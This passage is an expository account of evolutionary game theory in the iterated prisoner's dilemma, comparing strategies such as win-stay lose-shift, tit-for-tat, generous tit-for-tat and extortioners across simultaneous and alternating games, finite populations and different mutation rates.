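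The final rule was (0.999, 0.001, 0.007, 0.946), so it cooperated after mutual defection slightly less often than pure WSLS does. This difference matters with Axelrod's payoffs because ALLD scores slightly more than pure WSLS in a population of WSLS players. Against the final rule, ALLD averages about 2.94 points a round, while two players using that rule average 2.99. According to Brembs, lowering the probability of cooperating after mutual defection to 0.995 is enough to prevent ALLD from invading.

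### Why unconditional cooperators cannot drift in

The GTFT population in that run collapsed because nothing stopped more forgiving rules from spreading. When mistakes are rare, ALLC earns almost as much as GTFT among GTFT players, so it can become common by chance. ALLD can then invade by exploiting the ALLC players.

ALLC can't spread among WSLS players in this way. With Axelrod's payoffs and rare mistakes, it averages 1.5 points against them, while they average 3 with each other.

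WSLS players exploit ALLC because they defect again after DC, when they defected and their partner cooperated. The same response lets them recover from mistakes. If a WSLS player cooperated right after a mistaken defection, its WSLS partner would defect in that round, so their moves would still not match.

The weakness of WSLS is that it cooperates with ALLD every second round, so ALLD averages b/2 a round in a long donation game. WSLS can therefore resist ALLD only if b > 2c, and its continuation threshold gives the same limit in an endless game. For other payoffs, the condition is 2R > T + P. Axelrod's payoffs make the two sides equal, so a slight change in the rule or the error rate can decide whether ALLD invades.

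### WSLS and tit-for-tat in finite populations

Whether evolution favours TFT or WSLS also depends on which other rules are available. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007) studied this in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* for endless games with rare execution errors. They added mutation to the fixed-size population model of Nowak and colleagues, so offspring occasionally switched to a random other rule. A rule is "selected" if a very large population with very rare mutations spends nearly all its time with everyone following that rule.

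| Rules available | Rule selected in the donation game |
|---|---|
| ALLD, TFT | TFT whenever b > c |
| ALLD, TFT, ALLC | ALLD |
| ALLD, WSLS, with or without ALLC | WSLS if b > 3c and selection is weak, ALLD if b < 3c |
| ALLD, ALLC, TFT, WSLS | WSLS if b > 2c, ALLD if b < 2c |

TFT is selected only when ALLD is its sole rival. If unconditional cooperators (ALLC) are also present, they can replace TFT, and ALLD can then replace them.

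TFT makes it easier for WSLS to spread, though. Without TFT, WSLS has to displace ALLD directly. In a population split equally between the two, WSLS averages (b − c)/2 − c/4 and ALLD averages b/4, so WSLS earns more only if b > 3c. When selection is strong, the required ratio of b to c rises to about 3.6. If TFT is available, it displaces ALLD first, and WSLS can then spread among the TFT players. WSLS then only has to resist ALLD once it is established, which requires b > 2c. Imhof and colleagues call TFT the catalyst for cooperation and WSLS its target.

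They could not prove similar results with GTFT included, so they calculated the outcome numerically for 10,000 players with c = 1. The table gives the share of time the population spends with each rule, first with the four original rules and then with GTFT (q = 1/10) added. The population spends the remaining time with TFT and ALLC.

| b | ALLD, four rules | WSLS, four rules | ALLD, with GTFT | WSLS, with GTFT | GTFT |
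|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 97.4% | 0.8% | 35.9% | 0.4% | 63.3% |
| 2 | 92.0% | 6.1% | 30.3% | 2.0% | 67.4% |
| 2.5 | 3.4% | 96.5% | 3.4% | 94.5% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

GTFT does better than WSLS when the benefit is low because it gives less to defectors. With b = 1.5, ALLD averages 0.15 a round against GTFT with q = 1/10 but 0.75 against WSLS, while mutual cooperation yields only 0.5. The advantage depends on GTFT being only modestly generous. At the same benefit, its share falls to 3.8 per cent with q = 1/3, the highest q at which ALLD earns no more against GTFT than mutual cooperators earn, and to 0.8 per cent with q = 1/2.

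Imhof and colleagues chose their handful of rules in advance. Baek and colleagues compared whole classes of rules in finite populations and also found that WSLS worked best among memory-one rules when players gave up little by cooperating. In that case, allowing rules that involve chance did not increase cooperation, but it did when players could respond only to the partner's last move, because it made GTFT possible.

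### One mistake when players take turns

All of these results assume that both players choose before seeing the other's move in that round. In the alternating game, the players take turns, and each sees the other's last move before responding. A memory-one rule can still use a player's own last move and the partner's last move, but the two players no longer look back at the same pair of moves. Models of the alternating game usually use donation payoffs, because each act of help then has a fixed cost and benefit however the moves are grouped into rounds.

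The table shows how four rules play after A defects by mistake on the third move. One of them is firm but fair, or (1, 0, 1, 1), which defects only after a round in which the player cooperated and the partner defected. GTFT involves chance, so the table shows one possible course for it.

| Move | 1 (A) | 2 (B) | 3 (A, mistake) | 4 (B) | 5 (A) | 6 (B) | 7 (A) | 8 (B) | 9 (A) | 10 (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
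| TFT | C | C | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| WSLS | C | C | D | D | C | D | D | C | D | D |
| GTFT | C | C | D | D | D | C | C | C | C | C |
| Firm but fair | C | C | D | D | C | C | C | C | C | C |

When players alternate moves, a mistaken defection locks two TFT players into mutual defection, since each copies the move just before. They defect until one cooperates by mistake, then cooperate until the next mistaken defection. In the simultaneous game, they would instead take turns defecting after a mistaken defection.

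With WSLS, B cooperated and A defected, so B switches to defection on move 4. Both have now defected, so A switches back to cooperation on move 5. In the simultaneous game, B would have switched back at the same time. Here B has already seen A cooperate, so B counts its last defection as a win and repeats it. A has now been exploited, so it switches to defection. The pattern of two defections and one cooperation repeats indefinitely unless a player makes another mistake.

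Even then, a second mistake ends the pattern only if a player accidentally cooperates right after the partner has cooperated, which can happen on only one move in three. Two WSLS players therefore spend three quarters of a very long game in this pattern and a quarter cooperating steadily.

GTFT recovers as it does in the simultaneous game, after the same average number of retaliations. Firm but fair recovers without relying on chance. B retaliates once, A then cooperates because both have defected, and B cooperates in return instead of exploiting A. A and B have each defected once, so both lose b − c compared with uninterrupted cooperation.

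Firm but fair also owes this success to the timing of moves. If two firm-but-fair players move at the same time and one defects by mistake, that player cooperates in the next round while the other retaliates. They then take turns defecting until there is another mistake. The next table gives the share of moves on which two players with the same rule cooperate in a very long game, when mistakes are very rare and both kinds of mistake are equally likely.

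| Rule | Both move at once | Taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| TFT | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| WSLS | Nearly 1 | 1/2 |
| Firm but fair | 3/4 | Nearly 1 |
| GTFT | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 |

### The simulations of 1994

In *The alternating prisoner's dilemma*, Sigmund and Nowak (1994) let memory-one rules evolve in the alternating game. Evolution tended towards GTFT, whereas in the simultaneous game a WSLS rule often won. They found that WSLS could succeed in the alternating game only with a longer memory. Reactive rules, which respond only to the partner's last move, earn the same overall payoff in both games. TFT in the last table is an example, since mutual defection for half the time lowers its payoff as much as the mixture of patterns does in the simultaneous game.

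Frean's *The prisoner's dilemma without synchrony*, also from 1994, examined the same problem. Park, Nowak and Hilbe (2022), in *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, report that in both sets of early simulations, evolution often led to rules that were almost deterministic but chose at random whether to cooperate after mutual defection. Firm but fair is similar, but it always cooperates after mutual defection.

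A later study, *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, considered every rule that a machine with one or two internal states can follow. Forgiver is another name for the firm-but-fair strategy.

### What a full analysis confirmed and corrected

Park and colleagues found all the memory-one rules that can sustain full cooperation as a Nash equilibrium in the endless alternating game. Checking each rule against every possible alternative would normally be impractical, but they proved that in this game a player facing a memory-one partner loses nothing by ignoring its own last move. They therefore only had to check whether ALLD, ALLC, TFT or anti-tit-for-tat (which does the opposite of the partner's last move) would earn more against each rule.

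Without mistakes, the same memory-one rules sustain cooperation in both games, including WSLS and firm but fair when b is at least 2c. This fits the view in *Is the repeated prisoner's dilemma a good model of reciprocal altruism?* that a version with sequential moves shares the essential properties of the simultaneous one. Sigmund and Nowak had called the two games very different situations. Park and colleagues show that mistakes cause the difference in which memory-one rules sustain cooperation.

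With mistakes, WSLS no longer qualifies in the alternating game, as the 1994 simulations suggested, and neither does the simple form of firm but fair. Suppose a firm-but-fair player has just retaliated and it is the partner's turn. The firm-but-fair player will cooperate next even if the partner defects again, because it cooperates when both have just defected. The partner can therefore save c by defecting once more.

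The remedy is to cooperate after mutual defection only with some probability, q. If the partner cooperates, it pays c and raises the chance of cooperation in return from q to 1. The two sides balance when

b(1 − q) = c, or q = 1 − c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, q is 2/3, and an error rate of 2 per cent lowers it to 0.65. TFT would earn more than the established rule if q were higher, and ALLC would if q were lower.

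The resulting rule, which Park and colleagues call stochastic firm but fair, always reciprocates cooperation and always retaliates when exploited. GTFT, with q close to 1 − c/b, also qualifies, as does a continuous range of rules between the two that differ mainly in how often they forgive exploitation. The 1994 simulations had pointed to both ends of this range.

None of these rules is evolutionarily stable. To sustain cooperation despite mistakes in the alternating game, a rule must cooperate after DC, so it can't exploit ALLC. Unconditional cooperators therefore earn as much as the established players and can drift in, as they do in a GTFT population. The alternating game removes both advantages that made WSLS successful.

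Park and colleagues also simulated populations of 100 players with b = 3 and c = 1, starting from ALLD. Without mistakes, cooperation rates were almost identical in the two games. With a 2 per cent error rate, players cooperated less in the alternating game. The cooperative rules that evolved in that game nearly always reciprocated cooperation, and they cooperated about two thirds of the time after mutual defection, as the equation predicts.

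The gap in cooperation was largest at intermediate benefits and error rates, and it was often smaller than one would expect from the lack of a stable rule. In a finite population, chance eventually displaces even an evolutionarily stable rule, so long-run cooperation depends partly on how soon cooperative rules return. The main results also held when games lasted 25 rounds on average, but cooperation rarely evolved in either game when the average was below ten rounds.

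A longer memory does not clearly restore stability. Park and colleagues examined deterministic rules that use the last two rounds. Several highly cooperative rules were evolutionarily stable in the simultaneous game, but in the alternating game only ALLD was stable over a wide range of conditions. Cooperation still evolved about equally often in both games. So Sigmund and Nowak may be right that WSLS can succeed in the alternating game with more memory, but a rule could succeed there without being able to keep out every rival.

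### Which timing fits a real exchange

Moves count as simultaneous if neither player knows the other's current choice, even if one acts first. Two firms that submit sealed bids on different days are playing a simultaneous round. If one firm publishes its price and the other then responds, they are taking turns.

Most help between individuals is closer to the alternating game. Park and colleagues give as examples people who ask each other for favours, vampire bats that share blood with hungry companions, and ibis that take turns leading a flock in flight. In each case one side gives something up now and can expect a return only later.

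They also include sticklebacks, small fish that approach a predator in pairs to inspect it, but that case is less clear. If both fish swim forward at the same time in short, halting moves, each chooses its next move without knowing the other's, which is closer to the simultaneous game. If one waits to see whether the other advances, they are taking turns. Whether WSLS could sustain cooperation between them depends on which of these they do.

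Many exchanges follow neither pattern exactly, because one friend may need help twice before the other needs any. Park and colleagues modelled this by passing the turn to the other player with a fixed probability after each move. Rules similar to GTFT and stochastic firm-but-fair still sustained cooperation when that probability was one half. Cooperation was most likely to evolve when the players alternated strictly.

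## How a rule's success changes the population it then faces

A rule that scores well becomes more common, so every rule then meets it more often, and this can remove the conditions that made it successful. Axelrod saw this happen when he extended his second tournament into a simulation, described in his 1984 book. He added no new programs, and in each generation a program's share of the field grew or shrank in proportion to its score in the previous one.

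The programs that finished in the bottom third of the tournament had almost disappeared by the fiftieth generation. Harrington's entry, the only program in the top fifteen that was not nice, grew for about two hundred generations by exploiting weaker programs. When few of those remained, it could no longer keep up with the nice programs, and by the thousandth generation it had died out too. TFT kept its lead throughout.

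Three rules are enough to produce the same pattern. The population in the table starts with equal shares of ALLC, ALLD and TFT, and the payoffs are Axelrod's, with w = 0.9.

| Generation | ALLC | ALLD | TFT | ALLD's average score | TFT's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 24.7 | 23.0 |
| 4 | 20% | 41% | 39% | 19.5 | 21.3 |
| 10 | 13% | 21% | 66% | 18.0 | 25.7 |
| 20 | 14% | 0.4% | 86% | 19.0 | 29.9 |

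ALLD does best at first because it scores 50 points against each ALLC player. As ALLC becomes rarer, ALLD's average score falls below TFT's, and after the fourth generation ALLD's share shrinks.

ALLC survives at about 14 per cent. With almost no defectors left, ALLC and TFT score the same, so selection no longer changes their shares, though chance still does in a finite population. If ALLC's share rose above 4/9, ALLD would again outscore the cooperators, because it scores 14 points against TFT and 50 against ALLC, while the cooperators score 30 with each other.

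### From defection to generosity

In their 1992 paper on GTFT, Nowak and Sigmund simulated a population of reactive rules that, unlike Axelrod's programs, could make mistakes. They drew the rules at random and added a rule close to TFT. Rules close to ALLD spread first, and TFT almost disappeared. TFT then recovered and displaced the defectors, and GTFT later replaced TFT. Without the small group of TFT players, defection usually won.

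The payoffs for very long games with rare mistakes explain each step. Many randomly drawn rules respond only weakly to their partners' moves. Against a partner who cooperates half the time whatever happens, ALLD averages 3 points a round, TFT 2.25 and ALLC 1.5. ALLD therefore spreads until most of its partners are also defectors, against whom it gets only 1 point a round.

TFT also gets about 1 point a round from ALLD, but 2.25 from other TFT players. It can therefore invade once it exceeds about 0.8 per cent of the population, when the error rate is 1 per cent. GTFT with q = 1/3 could not have started the recovery, because it gets only 0.67 from ALLD and would have to exceed a third of the population before it scored more than the defectors.

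As tit-for-tat succeeds against defectors, it creates a population in which a more forgiving rule does better. In a population of tit-for-tat players and players who always defect, generous tit-for-tat earns more than tit-for-tat once tit-for-tat players make up about 31 per cent.

| Established rule | What it earns from its own kind | Next rule to spread | What the next rule earns from the established one |
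|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 1 | TFT | 1 |
| TFT | 2.25 | GTFT | 3 |
| GTFT | 3 | ALLC | 3 |
| ALLC | 3 | ALLD | 5 |

ALLC spreads among GTFT players only by chance, but defectors can return before it takes over completely. ALLD gets 2.33 points a round from GTFT and 5 from ALLC, so once ALLC players make up more than a quarter of the population, it averages more than the 3 points that cooperators get from each other. Nowak and Sigmund's 1992 simulations ended with GTFT, before the kind of collapse seen in their longer 1993 simulations.

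### Can any rule keep out every newcomer?

TFT is not evolutionarily stable, because ALLC can spread among TFT players by chance. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) argued in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* that no pure rule, meaning one that never chooses at random, is stable.

Their argument adds a few players of two kinds to a TFT population, with Axelrod's payoffs and w = 0.9. Some use tit for two tats, and others use suspicious tit-for-tat, which opens with defection. TFT and tit for two tats earn 30 points from each other and from their own kind. Against suspicious tit-for-tat, TFT earns about 23.7 points because the two take turns defecting, while tit for two tats ignores the opening defection and earns 27. Tit for two tats therefore does better than TFT as long as mutation keeps supplying suspicious players.

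All pure rules share a weakness if nobody makes mistakes. When a rule plays against itself, the game always takes the same course, so the rule's responses to situations that never arise don't affect its payoff. A mutant that differs only in those responses earns just as much. A second mutant can then bring about one of those situations and reward the first mutant's response to it.

Mistakes change this, because they make every situation possible even when a rule only meets itself. Boyd showed in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) that a pure rule can then be evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. ALLD and a modified version of TFT meet this condition, but ordinary TFT does not, because a TFT player would do better to forgive a partner's mistaken defection than to retaliate.

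Contrite TFT can avoid that problem because neither player has a reason to depart from the rule after a mistaken defection. With Axelrod's payoffs and w = 0.9, a player whose contrite partner has just defected by mistake gains 2 points by retaliating once, because the partner accepts the punishment and then cooperates. The partner can expect 27 points from accepting the punishment immediately, but only 25.3 from defecting once more and accepting it a round later.

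This kind of stability may give little protection in practice. An ALLC player in a contrite population does not retaliate, so it loses 2 points each time a partner defects by mistake. If that happens once in a thousand moves, ALLC earns only 0.002 points a round less than the contrite players. In a small population, chance can easily outweigh a difference that small.

### Invasions that need a stepping stone

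García and van Veelen use the term "indirect invasion" for cases where ALLC lets ALLD invade a TFT population, or suspicious tit-for-tat lets cooperators invade an ALLD population. In 2016 they published a proof that every Nash equilibrium is open to indirect invasion if players make no mistakes and the game is likely enough to continue.

This shows that a route out exists but not how often populations take it, so they also ran simulations. Each player followed a finite-state automaton that could have any number of states. A mutation could add or delete a state, change the move made in a state, or change which state came next. In the simulations in their 2018 article, the payoffs were T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, games lasted four rounds on average, and each player had a 1 in 10,000 chance of mutating per generation.

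Populations of 512 and 1,024 players moved repeatedly between cooperation and defection. García and van Veelen recorded only the rules needed to account for 90 per cent of the population, so that the constant arrival of unsuccessful mutants would not be counted as real change. In the 2016 paper, indirect invasions made up more than 80 per cent of the moves away from equilibrium in populations of more than 500 players, and up to 100 per cent in populations of 1,000.

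García and van Veelen also wrote a program that finds the best reply to any automaton, and used it to check whether a common rule was in Nash equilibrium with itself. Large populations spent almost all their time at such equilibria, but they did not necessarily stay at any one of them.

Short simulations can miss these changes in the population. In a 1987 study, Axelrod evolved rules that remembered three rounds, using 20 players and 50 to 150 generations. Most successful rules resembled TFT, although he also saw some cycles. A 1993 study by Fogel used 100 players and at most 1,000 generations. Cooperation emerged from a population of defectors, but García and van Veelen point out that the runs were too short to show whether cooperation would later collapse.

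### How long each part of the cycle lasts

In a population that keeps changing, a rule's success is best measured by how much of the time it is common. In *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005) studied finite populations with mutation whose players could use only ALLD, TFT or ALLC. The populations cycled from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back to ALLD. ALLD was the only strict Nash equilibrium, meaning the only rule that earned more against itself than any other rule earned against it. Yet under some conditions, the populations consisted mostly of TFT players almost all the time.

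The share of time a population spends with each rule depends on how quickly that rule gives way to the next. The table below applies the fixed-size population model of Nowak and colleagues to Axelrod's payoffs, with w = 0.9 and no mistakes. It assumes that fitness equals payoff and that mutations are so rare that each new rule either takes over or dies out before another appears.

| Number of players | Time with TFT | Time with ALLD | Time with ALLC |
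|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 68% | 25% | 7% |
| 200 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 2,000 | 5% | 95% | less than 1% |

TFT lasts a long time because ALLC can replace it only by chance. ALLC doesn't last, because nearly half of the ALLD mutants that arise in it take over. How long ALLD lasts depends on population size, because the descendants of a single TFT mutant must reach the invasion threshold by luck. That threshold is 3 individuals in a population of 20, 13 in a population of 200, and 119 in a population of 2,000.

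In the 2007 study by Imhof and colleagues, the same three rules led to ALLD. Rare mistakes gave ALLC a real advantage over TFT, so ALLC replaced TFT much sooner.

### Why frequent mutation can protect cooperation

Researchers often assume that mutations are extremely rare, which lets them calculate each mutant's chance of taking over with a formula and makes simulations much faster. But experiments suggest that people try new strategies far more often. Tkadlec and colleagues therefore varied the mutation rate, which is the chance that a player adopts a random rule instead of considering whether to copy someone else. They used endlessly repeated donation games, mostly in populations of 100 or 200 players with reactive rules.

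At the highest mutation rate, with every player always choosing at random, half of all moves would be cooperative. As the mutation rate fell, cooperation first dropped towards zero, because selection favoured defectors in such a mixed population. At a mutation rate of around 10 per cent, cooperation rose abruptly to nearly its maximum. It declined again as mutations became very rare, and was low at about 0.01 per cent. With 100 players, cooperation was highest at mutation rates of 1 to 3 per cent for reactive rules and 3 to 5 per cent for memory-one rules.

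To find out why, Tkadlec and colleagues limited the strategies to ALLD, ALLC and GTFT with q = 0.1. With b = 1, c = 0.7 and 100 players, cooperation was about 90 per cent at mutation rates of roughly 2.5 to 6 per cent. At rates below about 0.4 per cent, nearly everyone defected nearly all the time.

Mutation makes defection easier to displace. With these payoffs, GTFT earns more than ALLD once about 26 of the 100 players use it, and a steady supply of GTFT mutants makes that number easier to reach than if every GTFT player had to descend from a single mutant.

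Frequent mutation also works against the drift from GTFT to ALLC, because it keeps a few defectors in the population. ALLC loses 0.7 a round against a defector, while GTFT loses only 0.07. If defectors make up 1 per cent of the population, GTFT averages about 0.006 a round more than ALLC. This advantage is small compared with the 0.3 that two cooperators each earn, but it is always present.

Tkadlec and colleagues tested the role of ALLC by replacing it with a second copy of ALLD. Cooperation was then high at all sufficiently low mutation rates, so the presence of ALLC had made rare mutation harmful.

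Mutation helps only up to a point, because very frequent mutation overwhelms selection. Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, found that changes in mutation rate, replacement rate and memory could switch the evolutionary outcome between cooperation and defection.

### Cooperation when the cost almost equals the benefit

In an August 2026 preprint, Nowak extended this work to populations of up to 100,000. Tkadlec and colleagues had every player play every other, which takes too long in large populations, so Nowak had each player choose one partner at random. Players then averaged two games per generation. Raising the number of chosen partners from 1 to 100 made almost no difference.

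His main result is that cooperation can survive in large populations even when it is barely worthwhile. With b = 1 and memory-one rules, populations of 1,000 (with a mutation rate of 1 per cent) and 10,000 (0.1 per cent) reached high levels of cooperation at costs of up to 0.997. At a cost of 0.998, cooperation almost disappeared. In separate simulations with a cost of 0.99, cooperation failed completely in populations below about 2,500 but reached about 91 per cent in a population of 100,000.

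To explain the effect of population size, Nowak measured how long each phase lasted when the cost was 0.95. Defection could last around 100,000 generations when mutations were very rare, but only a few hundred at a mutation rate of about 0.5 per cent, because mutation supplied the rules similar to tit-for-tat that displace defectors. This happened in both small and large populations.

In a population of 100, more mutation always made cooperative phases shorter. But a mutation rate of about 0.03 per cent in a population of 1,000 extended them to around 50,000 generations, about two and a half times as long as when mutations were very rare. Nowak argues that cooperation usually ends because reciprocators drift towards being too lenient, and that a large population can hold a varied mix of rules that slows this drift.

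Cooperation in these populations is therefore long-lasting but not permanent. This is consistent with the results on instability, which show that every rule can be displaced but not how soon. If periods of cooperation last tens of thousands of generations and periods of defection only hundreds, the population cooperates nearly all the time.

The result also depends on how new rules arise. In most of Nowak's simulations, each probability in a mutant's rule had a one-third chance of taking the lowest allowed value and a one-third chance of taking the highest. One memory-one mutant in 81 was therefore as close to TFT as the model allowed. If mutation had drawn all four probabilities uniformly at random between 0 and 1, only about one mutant in 100 million would have had all four within 0.01 of TFT's.

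Nowak reports that the process was much less effective with even sampling. He also cites two earlier studies in which mutants with rules closer to their parents' led to less cooperation. The simulations may therefore fit people who switch between clear-cut rules better than organisms whose behaviour changes in small steps.

Noise was also very low. Players departed from the most predictable rules only once in 10,000 moves, and some games no longer reached high payoffs when this rose to about 1 per cent. At a cost of 0.99, noise of 1 per cent would harm reciprocators who respond only to the last move. Even against TFT, cooperating would raise the chance of cooperation in return by only 98 percentage points, so a player would give up 0.99 to gain an average of 0.98.

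Games also had to be long. Nowak found much the same results when games had a 0.1 per cent chance of ending after each round, but those games still lasted 1,000 rounds on average. Although these populations came close to the highest possible payoff, at a cost of 0.99 that payoff is only 0.01 a round.

### When play changes the payoffs too

Players' behaviour can change the payoffs as well as the population. People who overuse a shared resource, for example, may find less of it the next time they meet. In *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, Hilbe, Šimsa, Chatterjee and Nowak (2018) modelled this by letting players' moves decide which game they play next. In one version, players move to a valuable game if both cooperate and to a less valuable one if either defects. They found that cooperation could evolve much more often than if players stayed in either game permanently.

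WSLS shows how this can happen. Cooperation gives the other player a benefit of b₁ in the valuable game and b₂ in the less valuable one, at a cost of c in both. Suppose two WSLS players start in the valuable game, and one defects and receives b₁. In the second round they play the less valuable game, both defect, and neither gets anything. In the third round they both cooperate but are still in the less valuable game, so each gets b₂ − c. They then return to the valuable game.

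Over those three rounds the defector earns b₁ + b₂ − c, compared with 3(b₁ − c) from steady cooperation. In an endless game without mistakes, defecting does not pay if

2b₁ − b₂ ≥ 2c.

If the two games are the same, the condition 2b₁ − b₂ ≥ 2c becomes the usual one for WSLS, b ≥ 2c. With c = 1, b₁ = 1.8 and b₂ = 1.2, WSLS players can sustain cooperation when the two games are combined, since 2b₁ − b₂ is 2.4, but not in either game alone, since both benefits are below 2. A defector loses a round of cooperation and also spends two rounds in a poorer game.

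The link between play and payoffs can also discourage cooperation. Suppose instead that defection moves the players to the more valuable game, with b₁ = 2.5 after mutual cooperation and b₂ = 3.5 after any defection. WSLS could sustain cooperation in either game alone, but 2b₁ − b₂ is only 1.5, so a player gains by defecting.

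## Which rule is best when the population is unknown

In the settings described so far, anyone who knew the payoffs, the error rate and the other players' rules could work out which rule would earn the most. But people choosing a rule often don't know who the other players are. Researchers have ranked rules by at least eight criteria, and which rule comes out best depends on the criterion.

| Criterion | Question | Rules that do well |
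|---|---|---|
| Average score over a stated set of opponents | How much does the rule earn from these particular partners? | TFT in 1980, machine-trained rules in larger modern fields |
| Never scoring below the partner | Can any partner finish ahead? | ALLD, extortioners, and TFT in very long games |
| Being a best reply to oneself | If everyone else follows the rule, can one player gain by leaving it? | ALLD and, in long enough games, GTFT |
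| Evolutionary stability | Can the rule keep out every rare newcomer? | ALLD and contrite TFT, if players make mistakes |
| Time spent common | Under mutation and selection, how often does most of the population follow the rule? | ALLD, TFT, GTFT or WSLS, depending on the payoffs and the population |
| Smallest stabilising share | How many players must follow the rule before newcomers cannot reduce its share? | Nice rules that retaliate |
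| Worst-case score | How little can the rule earn? | ALLD, TFT and Grim |
| Greatest regret | How far can the rule fall short of the best reply to its partner? | WSLS in the example below |

### What each criterion measures

The simplest way to compare rules is by average score. If a share x(Y) of the partners follow rule Y, rule X's average score is the sum of x(Y) × E(X, Y) over all the rules present. The result holds only for that set of partners, and a designer who knows the set can prepare for it. In *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) trained rules against more than 170 opponents, and every trained rule won standard tournaments against those same opponents.

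Glynatsi and colleagues complain that people who introduce a new rule often call it the best after testing it on a few hand-picked opponents. They drew opponents at random for their own tournaments, but they still had to choose how to combine the results, and they used each rule's median rank. By that measure, TFT did worse in standard tournaments than Gradual, a rule that punishes each further defection with a longer run of defections. But Gradual had more very good and very bad ranks, so a cautious player might still prefer TFT. Rapoport, Seale and Colman regrouped Axelrod's first tournament and found that the format also affects the results.

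A rule can meet two of the criteria, being a best reply to itself and being evolutionarily stable, and still be unable to spread when it is rare, because both criteria assume that nearly everyone already follows it. *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2018) tested all pairs of 164 rules in finite populations and found that the best invaders and the best defenders were different rules. The best invaders had been trained for a high total payoff, while the best defenders used a "handshake", an opening sequence of moves that lets copies of a rule recognise each other.

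*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) measures how much of the time a type of rule is common in simulated populations with mutation and selection. It compares how often the populations are close to that type of rule with how often they would be if payoffs had no influence on copying. Without this comparison, a type of rule could seem successful only because mutation produces it often.

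Bendor and Swistak (1997), in *The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation*, looked for the smallest share of the population at which a rule becomes stable. Suppose a share x plays TFT in a very long game without mistakes, and everyone else follows a rule with a handshake, so that they cooperate with each other and defect against TFT. With Axelrod's payoffs, TFT averages 3x + (1 − x) and the handshake players average x + 3(1 − x), so TFT does better if it has more than half the population. ALLD needs at least 16/17 of the population when w = 0.9, because TFT players can spread among defectors once they exceed 1/17. This minimum approaches the whole population as games get longer.

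Bendor and Swistak prove a general version of this for a large class of games. Conditional cooperators that retaliate need the smallest share of the population to remain stable, less efficient rules need a larger share, and pure defection is the least robust. They conclude that part of Axelrod's evolutionary account is false, but that he was right in this one sense about the advantage of retaliatory cooperation.

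The last two criteria, worst-case score and greatest regret, require no estimate of how common each partner is. The worst-case score is the lowest payoff that any partner can impose. No rule can guarantee more than P, because the partner may always defect. In a long game, TFT, Grim and ALLD all guarantee P, so this criterion can't distinguish TFT from ALLD. Greatest regret can, because it also counts missed opportunities. The regret of rule X against a partner who plays Y is the best score that any rule could get against Y, minus E(X, Y). The greatest regret is the largest regret over all the partners considered.

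### Why extortioners win every pairing and lose in a population

TFT can at best draw with its partner. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that some memory-one rules are guaranteed to outscore any partner who earns more than P. These zero-determinant rules, called extortioners, claim a larger share of the surplus, which is the amount by which a player's average payoff exceeds P.

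With Axelrod's payoffs, one extortioner cooperates with probabilities (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) after CC, CD, DC and DD. Its surplus is always three times its partner's. An elementary proof by Hilbe and colleagues explains why. Over a long game, a player must switch from cooperation to defection as often as from defection to cooperation, give or take one switch. The extortioner switches to defection with probability 2/13 after CC and 1/2 after CD. It switches to cooperation with probability 7/26 after DC and never after DD. In the long run, therefore,

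(2/13)v(CC) + (1/2)v(CD) = (7/26)v(DC), or 4v(CC) + 13v(CD) = 7v(DC).

The extortioner's surplus is 2v(CC) − v(CD) + 4v(DC), and the partner's is 2v(CC) + 4v(CD) − v(DC). The first minus three times the second is

7v(DC) − 4v(CC) − 13v(CD),

which the previous equation makes zero. The partner's rule doesn't appear anywhere in this argument, so a longer memory or a cleverer plan cannot change the ratio.

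The partner can raise its own score only by raising the extortioner's by three times as much. It does best by always cooperating, which gives the extortioner an average of about 3.73 points and the partner about 1.91. Press and Dyson also simulated a partner that kept adjusting its strategy slightly to improve its own score against an extortioner with a factor of 5. In all ten runs, the extortioner reached its maximum of 3.94, while the partner got 1.59. A partner who understands the situation can instead refuse to cooperate, which lowers both scores, in the hope that the extortioner will settle for less. This works only if the extortioner notices and is willing to change.

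Two extortioners cannot each earn three times the other's surplus unless both surpluses are zero, so each averages 1 point, the same as two players who always defect. An extortioner also gets only 1 point from ALLD or TFT. In a population of extortioners, a single ALLC player loses every match but earns 1.91 points a round, while everyone else earns about 1.

Extortion does well only while there are enough partners to extort, and those partners become scarcer as extortioners spread. If extortioners and ALLC players are the only types present, the population settles at four extortioners to every five ALLC players, and both types average about 2.5 points. An ALLD player who arrived then would average 3.2.

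Hilbe and colleagues found that extortioners did not last in reasonably large populations, though they could help cooperation start. Extortioners score the same as ALLD among defectors, so they can become common by chance, and WSLS can then displace them. In the donation game, WSLS outscores extortioners with an extortion factor of 3 in any population of more than four players. Extortioners did well in very small populations, where beating a partner also means beating a large part of the competition. With the parameters Hilbe and colleagues used, this advantage disappeared above about ten players.

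Extortion can also last if the two players belong to separate populations, because extortioners then never meet each other. Hilbe and colleagues simulated hosts and the symbionts that live inside them. When the symbionts adapted faster, the hosts evolved to extort them and took more than 90 per cent of the surplus. Never scoring below the partner is therefore a sensible aim for a player who faces a few fixed rivals or can outlast a partner that adapts, but a poor aim for a rule that will meet many copies of itself.

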